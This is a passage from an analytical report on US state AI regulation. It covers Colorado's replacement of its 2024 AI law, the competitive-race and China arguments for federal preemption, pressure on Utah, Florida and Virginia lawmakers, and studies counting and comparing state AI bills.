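The argument that the AI law drove Palantir out of Colorado rests on the company's latest risk report to investors. The report compared Colorado's law to the EU's AI Act and warned that compliance "may be difficult, onerous, and costly". *Palantir’s exit is Colorado’s wake-up call*, a Denver Gazette editorial published later that month, quoted this and said that Palantir had included the law "in its calculus for leaving". The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, went further and reported that Palantir had cited the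 policy as a reason for its exit. But the quoted passage is about the cost of complying and doesn't mention moving. Public companies list many things that might hurt them in these reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

Palantir had other reasons to leave. Protesters had repeatedly targeted the Denver office over the company's contracts with US immigration authorities and the Israeli military, and vandals had struck it the year before. Two of the state's Democratic members of Congress were giving away donations linked to the company. Alendra Harris of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, told CBS News that no single thing had driven Palantir out, though she thought the protests were a big factor and the AI law added pressure. Florida also has no personal income tax. Moving would have done little to help the company escape the law, which applied to anyone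 doing business in Colorado.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Polis said that Palantir employed about 500 people in Denver. The Common Sense Institute counted 87, according to Denver7's *Departure of Colorado’s largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain*, and projected that their departure would eliminate 724 jobs in the state once it affected suppliers and others. The Denver Gazette's editorial, citing the same report, described the 724 as Palantir's own staff. On Denver7's account, the state would lose about eight jobs for each employee who leaves. The 87 include five executives who made nearly $30 million between them in 2024, which may partly explain the high ratio. The projection also depends on the employees leaving, and Polis said on the day of the announcement that it wasn't clear whether the move would affect any jobs.

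The wider evidence is no stronger. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report from that May, cites a chamber of commerce study that linked 98 companies to lost workers since 2019. The count includes both companies that left and companies that considered Colorado but chose somewhere else. That is about 14 a year over seven years, more than five of which came before the AI law existed. Polis replied that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, but PYMNTS reports no number from him. Neither the study nor Polis's reply isolates the effect of the AI law, and a state could gain companies overall while still losing a few to one bad law.

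Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic, told the Journal "We might leave" and said Texas and North Carolina would love to have his company. He was complaining about regulatory delays to projects already under way, which the AI law can't have caused because it was not yet in force. Brianna Titone, who sponsored the law in the House, called such threats "a scare tactic".

The Common Sense Institute had also estimated in 2025 that the original law could lead to the loss of 30,000 technology jobs. Nobody can test that estimate, because the law never took effect. Any company that left Colorado over the law was therefore reacting to costs it expected.

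### What the order of events can show

Polis had wanted a weaker law since the month he signed the first one, and in June 2024 he, Weiser and Rodriguez set out planned changes, citing competitiveness. The lawsuit came 22 months later, so it can't be why they first wanted to weaken the law.

The race argument can't explain the timing by itself either. Colorado's politicians had heard it since 2024, but the legislature failed to agree on a rewrite in two sessions in 2025. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the work group produced a deal, Palantir left, and the federal government turned against the law, first in Trump's order and then in court.

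The court order probably wasn't the main reason Colorado replaced its law, although the new law followed 17 days later. The judge ruled on no part of xAI's case, and he granted the pause because a replacement was already likely. The pause also removed some of the urgency, because no company would have faced enforcement on June 30 even if the legislature had passed nothing. The work group had already been negotiating for months when xAI sued. The bill cleared both chambers eight days after its introduction, so its sponsors had probably settled most of the deal beforehand.

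The lawsuit could still have mattered by lowering S, the value the state placed on keeping the old law. A duty of care is worth less if a court may strike it down or if nobody enforces it while the case is pending. That would help explain why the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado supported the replacement at the same hearing as the Colorado Technology Association. The ACLU may simply have decided that human review and notices were the best terms available.

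The replacement law only partly matches the changes proposed in the June 2024 letter. As the letter promised, it shifted from advance duties towards investigation after the fact. But the letter also called for a narrower definition of AI, and the new definition covers more technology. The letter proposed moving the burden from companies that use AI to companies that build it, yet companies that use AI still have most of the remaining duties. It also proposed that consumers take appeals to the attorney general, while the new law keeps human review by the company itself. The letter did not propose dropping the duty of care, which is the biggest cut in the final text. So the race argument seems to have put revision on the agenda, and other people's demands then shaped much of the revision.

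Polis and Rodriguez also gave different reasons for replacing the law. Polis said that doing so would "boost Colorado innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Rodriguez said that his first law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Two years earlier, Rodriguez had promised revisions on competitive grounds, but by 2026 he was talking about overreach and balance.

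The legislature's other decisions in 2026 don't suggest panic about losing the AI industry. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff, lists new rules on chatbots used by children and limits on AI in psychotherapy. A 20-year tax exemption for data centres, which states often use to attract investment, did not pass, though neither did a bill to regulate them. Legislators also passed a bill against using surveillance data to set prices and wages, but Polis vetoed it. The race argument seems to have influenced the governor more than the legislature.

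This evidence cannot show whether Colorado would have kept the law if nobody had mentioned rival states. The fear of losing business, the hospitals' objections, the lawsuit and the pressure from Washington all pushed toward replacing it, and a single state's experience cannot separate their effects.

### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

The other states that considered laws like Colorado's offer a rough comparison. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He called it "burdensome" to the industry, according to Arnold & Porter, and warned in his veto message that it would harm job creation and business investment in Virginia. Of the decisions in these three states, Youngkin's veto was the most openly based on competition for business. He left office in January 2026, but in February Virginia's legislators put off most AI bills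 until 2027, so his veto was not the only obstacle.

Texas narrowed its bill before passing it. The first version, HB 1709, would have put Colorado-style duties on high-risk systems. HB 149, which became law in 2025, prohibits only intentional discrimination. A hiring program that unintentionally rejects more women than men could have broken Colorado's 2024 law but would not break the Texas one. Arnold & Porter record the change without attributing it to competition. Companies elsewhere were already threatening to move to Texas, so fear of losing companies seems a less likely motive than local objections to the duties, although passing no law would have burdened companies even less.

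Connecticut's 2024 bill, which closely resembled Colorado's, died after Governor Lamont threatened to veto it. Press reports attributed the threat to his fear of stifling a young industry. Another attempt failed in 2025. In 2026, the year Colorado retreated, Connecticut passed an act that covers AI in employment decisions. Employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, though courts can count bias testing in their favour. The act also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and regulates chatbots. It is narrower than the 2024 bill, but Connecticut had no such rules before.

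The order of these events partly fits a race to the bottom. Lamont's threat came in May 2024, Virginia's veto and the narrower Texas law in 2025, and Colorado's delay and replacement after that. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to keep Colorado's law consistent with other states' rules, so each retreat elsewhere gave them another reason to loosen it. But their plan to revise the law came before Virginia and Texas acted, and Connecticut's new act departed from the pattern of retreat.

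Colorado also seems to have borrowed from a stricter state. Its new law uses the same term as rules that California adopted in 2025, "automated decision-making technology", and gives consumers similar rights, though the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that California goes further by letting people opt out. The firm also sees a resemblance in the exemptions, but that is weaker evidence of borrowing, because Colorado's 2024 law already exempted calculators, firewalls, spell-checkers and most of the other tools on California's list.

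## The China argument in federal attempts to stop state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws in general, though Colorado's was the only one it named. The order was one of several federal attempts since May 2025 to block such laws, and supporters of these attempts have often argued that the United States must beat China. When a governor worries about losing companies to Texas, the state can choose to soften its own bill and accept the consequences. The federal government instead uses the threat of a foreign rival to justify taking that decision away from the states.

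### Where the argument came from

American fear of losing an AI race to China grew after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. People were already describing AI as a contest before then. For *Contending Frames*, a Georgetown University study, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million news articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted 1,702 uses of a competition frame, meaning words such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" near a mention of AI. In 2020 this frame appeared 728 times, about as often as the frames of killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush combined (734).

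Even so, only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles used the competition frame, and its share had peaked in 2015, before the Chinese plan. The count also includes rivalry between companies. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses of the frame, more than any newspaper. These figures don't measure how often people used competition as an argument against rules.

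The 2026 paper *When the Chips are Down* examines that narrower use, and one of its four authors summarises it in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators after a privacy scandal at the company that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race. The group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

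Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the paper, concluded that the story of China racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In 2019, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had already identified that industry and the defence establishment as the loudest voices on the subject. This history shows that companies found the argument useful, though they may also have believed it. It does not show that the argument worked.

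People have also used the argument to support both government intervention and deregulation. From October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly so that the United States would reach very capable AI first. This was a large government intervention in the market. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

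### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race. Ted Cruz, the Republican who called the hearing, said "America has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri cites all three quotations as examples of how both parties shared the race frame.

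The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to ML Strategies (2026), a consulting firm. Cruz and Cantwell both voted to remove it. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters must have joined the majority once they knew they had lost. But the vote is still good evidence that agreement about China doesn't produce agreement about state laws, since a Republican-majority Senate rejected a ban that the Republican House had passed.

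One reason is that Republican states have AI laws too. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Whittaker calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology and notes that governors were defending their states' rules against the White House.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to ban state AI laws. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reports that they were considering adding the ban to the annual defence bill. Trump backed the idea on social media, writing that investment in AI was making the US economy the "hottest" in the world but that overregulation by the states was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" (quoted in Hendrix (2025), *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). In the same post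 he warned that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Congress again failed to pass a ban.

### The December order and its leaked draft

While Congress was still considering the defence bill, the administration circulated a draft executive order. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the draft leaked on November 20, was apparently paused, and was signed as an order on December 11.

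The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with the race. Trump declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not mention China by name. The order then directed federal agencies to put pressure on states:

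- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to part of the remaining federal money for broadband networks, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
- Two federal regulators had to consider whether national rules could override state laws on disclosure and on altering a model's truthful outputs.

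An executive order can't overturn a state law, as JD Supra's *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026* points out. Only Congress and the courts can do that, so companies still had to comply with state laws.

In the draft order, which Transformer published in full, Trump criticised California as well as Colorado. He described California's SB 53, without giving its number, as "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe. He also blamed state laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed order omits both passages and limits the task force to laws that conflict with the order's policy. Under the signed order, the administration's proposal to Congress should also leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

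Both versions of the order use nearly the same sentence about a race with adversaries, so the race argument can't explain why the order became milder. DLA Piper reports that earlier attempts at preemption had met criticism from both parties and from some governors, which is a likelier cause. The change also helped California less than it seems to, because the Commerce Department still had to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a challenge to SB 53 would probably rest on that argument.

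The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but other parts of the order were still stalled in late May, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for listing onerous state laws.

### The proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework urging Congress to replace differing state AI laws with a federal rulebook. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework created no immediate duties for companies.

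In May the White House postponed a planned federal order on AI safety and gave China as a reason. The order would have applied nationwide, so it would not have added to a patchwork of state laws. The White House was therefore using the race with China as an argument against even a uniform safety rule.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a different kind of proposal on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group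 thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The 2025 proposal would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without imposing any federal safety duties. The June draft would have blocked them for three years and required audits twice as frequent as those in Illinois's SB 315. Supporters of preemption had evidently learned that the race argument wouldn't get a ban through Congress unless they also offered some regulation.

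The government's chip policy also makes it hard to treat the race as its only motive. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Cruz said at an event in September 2025 that beating China should come before regulating AI. At the same event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of selling advanced chips to China, "it is mortgaging our future as a country". By then the administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes as a sign that the government "has not consistently adopted a racing posture".

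Sacks's answer was that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", so selling chips abroad is part of the race. But by that definition, it is harder to see how a state law requiring a few large developers to publish safety plans could make the United States lose.

### What happened to bills in Utah, Florida and Virginia

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of a state bill that failed after federal intervention. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and former Google executive. According to PYMNTS, the bill applied only to the largest models, required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, protected whistleblowers and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee supported it unanimously.

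On February 12, 2026, a White House office sent the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials also talked to Fiefia several times, urged him to drop the bill and told him that no changes would help. Within days of the memo, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that it never received a final vote.

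The memo contained no argument about China and no threat of a lawsuit or loss of funds. Legislators had just backed the bill unanimously in committee, and News From The States reports that they went on advancing bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes, so they hadn't turned against AI rules in general. Federal opposition is the best explanation for the bill's failure. It probably worked through party loyalty, since Republicans control both the White House and Utah's legislature. The officials may have raised China in their conversations with Fiefia, but they seem not to have persuaded him.

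Fiefia made his own race argument, in which competition was the reason to regulate. In the floor debate, he told the House about a teenager's suicide and said the company behind the chatbot involved had "rushed out" its product to beat a competitor.

As the law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out, the intervention was also hard to reconcile with the December order, in which Trump had told his advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of their preemption proposal. In a joint letter, Republican legislators objected to officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states" (Mintz, 2026).

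The evidence from Florida is less clear. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would, among other things, have given parents the right to control their children's conversations with chatbots. The state Senate passed it as SB 482 by 35 votes to 2 on March 4, but it died in the House on March 13 (Florida Senate, 2026). The House speaker, Daniel Perez, said he agreed with the White House that the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Miami Herald. The administration had reportedly contacted him about the bill.

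When DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in April, Perez refused to take it up. This time he said that nobody had filed a bill beforehand (Mitchell (2026), *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

Perez and DeSantis were already feuding, though, and the House had opposed most of the governor's ideas, so the White House's position may have given Perez a convenient reason to do what he already wanted to do. But late in the regular session the House began advancing a version of DeSantis's bill on data centres, according to WLRN (2026), so it wasn't blocking everything he proposed. Federal pressure probably contributed, but much less clearly than in Utah.

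Democrats control Virginia's legislature and had no partisan reason to obey Trump. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) attributes the legislature's caution on AI bills that year to the threat to broadband funding. If this is right, the threat influenced lawmakers before the Commerce Department had named any state law as onerous. MultiState advises companies on state legislation and gives only its own judgment of the lawmakers' motives, so other causes could have played a part.

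New York, Illinois and California still adopted AI laws after the order, but Democrats govern all three, and their leaders had little to lose politically by defying Trump. MultiState found that the number of state AI bills kept rising in 2026, with sponsors from both parties.

### The argument and the threats behind it

The calculation from the first section needs another term to cover these cases. Let q be the chance that Washington punishes a state for its rule, and F the cost of the punishment to the state, whether that is lost money, a lawsuit or a quarrel with the president's party. The state now relaxes the rule if

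p × L + q × F > S.

In the earlier example, p is 2 percent, L is 100 and S is 5. The expected loss of business is 2, which is less than S, so the state keeps its rule. A 40 percent chance of losing federal money worth 10 adds 4 to the expected loss. The total is now 6, which is more than S, so the state drops the rule, although nobody has changed their mind about whether companies will leave or whether China will win.

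The evidence from the states fits this second term better than the first. Virginia's legislators seem to have worried about money, and Utah's about the White House. In Colorado, xAI's lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined, added to an older fear of losing business. Perez talked about a patchwork of laws. None of the state politicians who dropped these bills is on record as doing so to beat China.

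The China argument still mattered at an earlier stage. Trump used it to justify the executive order that created the task force and threatened states' broadband funding. The evidence can't show whether he would have issued the order without the argument, since his allies in the technology industry also disliked state laws for other reasons, including cost.

### Is one national rule better?

The case for a national rule doesn't depend on China. In the order, Trump argued that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Spillovers are a stronger argument in theory. Suppose a rule has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a national loss of 10,000 units, so the expected loss is 10. Utah, with about 1 percent of the country's population, would count only its own share, about 0.1. A state could therefore keep a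 rule that is bad for the country, and only a national government would weigh the full loss.

A state's safety rule has benefits as well as costs that spill over to other states, and a single state undercounts both just as badly. These spillovers are a reason to have a national rule, but not a reason to expect that the right national policy is a weak rule or no rule.

The patchwork of state laws is also thinner than it looks from the number of bills. In the draft order, Trump complained of more than 1,000 state AI bills, but most bills never become law. MultiState counts hundreds of enacted laws, but says most either are not very substantive, such as those creating study committees or school guidelines, or place no duties on companies that build or use AI. Frontier laws closely resemble one another because New York and Illinois copied California. The complaint has more force for high-risk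 laws, since a company that sells hiring software faces quite different duties in Colorado, Texas and California.

States that opposed preemption replied mainly that Congress had nothing to replace their laws with. Tom Leek, the Republican who sponsored Florida's SB 482, told a committee, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you" (Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026)). Alvarez, at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. A floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the main complaint about the patchwork. Neither side liked the June draft, which combined federal duties with a temporary ceiling on state laws.

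### After the November 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterm elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes political funds that aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The largest, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer. Democrats nonetheless won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027.

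McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI in September, before the elections, but had no quick way to do it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, expects the new members to want heavy rules and Trump to veto them. He hopes this will push both sides towards a light federal law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

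Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a law that Trump opposes. Trump needs Democratic votes to preempt state laws by statute. The most likely deal would combine real federal duties with some limit on the states, as the June draft did. The two parties would have to agree on how strict the duties are and how long the limit lasts. State laws remain enforceable unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down.

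## What counts and text comparisons of state AI bills show

California, New York, Illinois and Colorado attracted attention because of dramatic events around their AI bills. Most AI bills die without press coverage, so states where the race argument failed or nobody made it are easy to overlook. Researchers have therefore collected AI bills from all fifty states, counted them, compared their wording and looked for what the states that pass them have in common.

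### Many proposals, few duties on companies

Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, identified 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills. A language model sorted the AI bills by purpose, and people checked the results. Of the 3,124, 61.7 percent would regulate AI. A quarter were purely procedural, such as bills to set up a task force or request a report, and the remaining eighth or so would promote AI.

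Fear of losing companies evidently hasn't stopped legislators from proposing AI rules, but few proposals become law, and fewer still bind companies. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, cites a MultiState count that 136 of 1,136 AI bills became law in 2025, and says only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also read 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, from 12 states, placed duties on developers or deployers. The Institute for Family Studies published the memo to argue that state laws are not a dangerous patchwork, so it had a reason to stress the low numbers. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) was not making that argument, and it also found that only about 9 percent of 210 bills that could affect private companies had passed.

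Totals depend on which bills are counted as AI bills. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from UC Davis, reports that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in the National Conference of State Legislatures' widely used database were unrelated to AI. After removing them, the university's researchers counted 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most, with a combined 43, and California was not in the top ten. These figures don't measure stringency. For example, the count for Texas, the state that companies elsewhere threaten to move to, includes the law that it narrowed before passing.

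### How a program spots copying

Suppose two states define the same term. These definitions are invented:

- State A: "Consequential decision means a decision that affects a person's access to housing, credit, insurance or a job."
- State B: "Consequential decision means a decision that affects a person's access to housing, credit or a job."

A program can turn State A's sentence into State B's by deleting 11 characters (the word "insurance", a comma and a space). The sentences have 209 characters between them, so a simple similarity score is 1 − 11/209, or about 95 percent. Two drafters working separately would hardly ever write sentences that similar. But the score doesn't show that State B has left insurers out. And if State C covered the same decisions in its own words, its sentence would score low even if its drafters had worked directly from A's law.

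Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), from Brown University and the ACLU, used a version of this score in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They searched 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 for sentences from three model bills, which are templates that outside groups offer to legislators. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote one. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. The researchers ignored sentences of fewer than ten words and called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 percent or more against it.

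| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That is at most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent of the total. The templates seem to have spread along party lines. Five of the 12 bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee text were in Congress, and the rest in Illinois, New York, Massachusetts and Washington. The four resembling ALEC's text were in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah, which all have Republican legislatures. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may partly explain why Workday's template faded.

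A text match doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, yet four of the similar bills date from that year, so the template's text probably came from some of them or from a shared earlier source. Which bills match also depends on the similarity threshold. In 2024, journalists at The Record linked six state bills to Workday's template. Pham and colleagues' method missed one of these, from Connecticut, and added one from Oklahoma.

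Comparing texts can also show what drafters left out. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but omits its entire title on data security. If states are racing to the bottom, their bills should have similar gaps, and each copy should be a little shorter than the one before it.

### Most repetition happens within a state

Templates are only one source of shared wording. In a 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim looked for similar text across more than 600 AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was within single states. Sponsors brought back failed bills in later sessions, or several nearly identical bills appeared in the same session, which Kim reads as symbolic. States also came to use similar rhetoric. They reused little text from other states' earlier sessions,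 which Kim takes as a sign of cautious or selective diffusion. A high overall similarity figure may therefore partly reflect sponsors refiling their own bills.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, also concludes that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions. It covers the same years and also more than 600 bills, so it probably draws on the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

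Borrowed definitions can end up in laws with very different aims. Gluck and colleagues found Colorado's 2024 vocabulary of "high-risk" systems and "consequential decisions" in later laws from both parties. Utah used it to narrow an existing disclosure rule to high-risk conversations. Montana's law requires a risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it is better known for creating a "right to compute", which limits the state's power to restrict AI. Someone who counted shared phrases would conclude that Colorado's influence had spread, even though these laws adopted few of its duties.

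Copying is easy to find where little is at stake for companies. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) identifies passages that West Virginia's and Utah's guidance shares with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Its comparison covers identical runs of five, eight and ten words and, separately, sentences that are close in meaning. The second check would catch some of the paraphrasing that went undetected in State C.

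### Which states pass AI laws

Other studies examine what kinds of states adopt AI bills rather than how the bills are worded. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, covers 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. It estimates how each state's circumstances in a given year changed its chance of adopting a bill.

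Each extra percentage point of unemployment cut the odds of adoption by about 65 percent, so a state with a 20 percent chance of passing an AI law would have had about an 8 percent chance with one point more unemployment. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. This is close to the race argument, since a government facing high unemployment has more to lose if a company leaves (a larger L in the earlier calculation). But the study period includes 2020, when the pandemic pushed up unemployment and cut many legislative sessions short. The study also linked high inflation to fewer AI laws, but this evidence is weaker because it uses the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year.

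States where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were more likely to adopt AI laws, but the result was only weakly significant. Democratic legislators were more likely to vote for consumer protection bills, while votes on other AI bills, mostly about economic development, followed no clear party pattern. States were not significantly more or less likely to adopt an AI law when neighbouring or politically similar states had already done so.

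In the Niskanen Center interview *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said that states were not yet passing copycat laws but were competing to attract AI investment and data centres, and that even Democrats had become hesitant to restrict the industry. In this account, states do compete, but mainly through what they offer companies. If Parinandi is right about Democrats, competition would be affecting safety rules too, but that remark rests on observation and not on the 181 bills.

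UC Davis researchers reach a different conclusion about neighbouring states. Their preliminary results, which cover the period up to 2025, show that a state is significantly more likely to enact AI laws when nearby states have done so. They don't report the size of the effect. The two findings could both be right, because few states had passed any AI laws by 2022.

Even firm evidence that neighbouring states tend to adopt AI laws together would not show which theory is right. A race to the bottom, a California effect, or legislators reading news from nearby states would each produce that pattern, and a count of adoptions doesn't show whether the laws were getting weaker or stronger.

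Party control offers a slightly better test of whether fear of losing business drives these laws. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 state policies on subjects from guns to taxes (Woojin Kim, not the author of the dissertation). Until 2000, the best predictor of a state adopting a policy was adoption by nearby states; since then, it has been adoption by states run by the same party. The data stop in 2020 and the results are descriptive, as DellaVigna and Kim say. Still, a company that leaves Colorado can go to Texas as easily as to Illinois, so a government worried about departures should watch rivals of both parties. If AI laws mostly follow party, as many recent laws do, fear of losing business is probably not the main reason they spread or stall.

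Two Brookings studies find a similar pattern using a different method, looking for combinations of traits shared by states with many AI bills. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills and found the most activity in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in rich states with Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states, and older and poorer ones, introduced few bills.

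In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a follow-up study of 386 bills, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report that 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance had passed, the highest rate of any group. Bills protecting individuals had the lowest rate. Rich, Democratic-leaning states often failed to pass their bills, and the researchers speculate that powerful technology companies persuaded legislators to stall them.

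Of these studies' results, this one comes nearest to supporting the race argument, but it is a guess about motive, and a company can stall a bill without threatening to leave. Other results point the opposite way. The same study found fewer failed bills in states with strong business sectors, and Kim found that bills were more likely to pass where technology employment was higher. If fear of losing AI companies were decisive, the states with the most technology jobs should be the most reluctant to regulate. However, neither study separates bills that burden companies from bills that subsidise them, so a state could pass many AI bills because it is courting the industry. Kim's strongest political predictor of passage was sponsors' alignment with both the legislature and the governor.

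### Does any of this look like a race?

If states are in a race to the bottom, fifty-state data should show rules weakening in clusters of states that compete for the same companies. If there is a California effect, a large state's strict text should appear in other states with its duties intact. If domestic politics decides which rules a state adopts, party, money and legislative capacity should predict them best, and knowing what other states did should improve the prediction little.

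The studies up to 2025 mostly fit the domestic politics pattern. Events since 2025 are more mixed, with signs of the other two patterns.

State laws on high-risk AI did weaken. Gluck and colleagues found that no state passed a new stand-alone high-risk law in 2025, and that legislators were replacing duties such as impact assessments with disclosure. Opponents of the broad laws warned that they would stifle innovation and harm American competitiveness. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. But a shared cause, such as Colorado's troubles with its own law, an industry campaign or pressure from Washington, could also explain why the retreat took place across the country at once.

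Chatbot laws showed the opposite pattern. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. By July 2026, 14 more states had passed similar laws. Brennen found that most built on the first two, requiring warnings that the chatbot isn't human and steps to address self-harm. Eight of the 14 states had Republican governors and legislatures. Republican-backed bills were also more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight, so in some respects the later states went further than California.

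The copying of chatbot rules is the clearest example in the fifty-state counts of strict rules spreading from large states. It is less clearly a California effect in Vogel's sense, because Brennen doesn't report that chatbot companies asked other states to copy the rules. Other factors could also explain the copying. Reports of teenagers' suicides had alarmed both parties, and Trump's December order had signalled that the federal government would not challenge child-safety laws.

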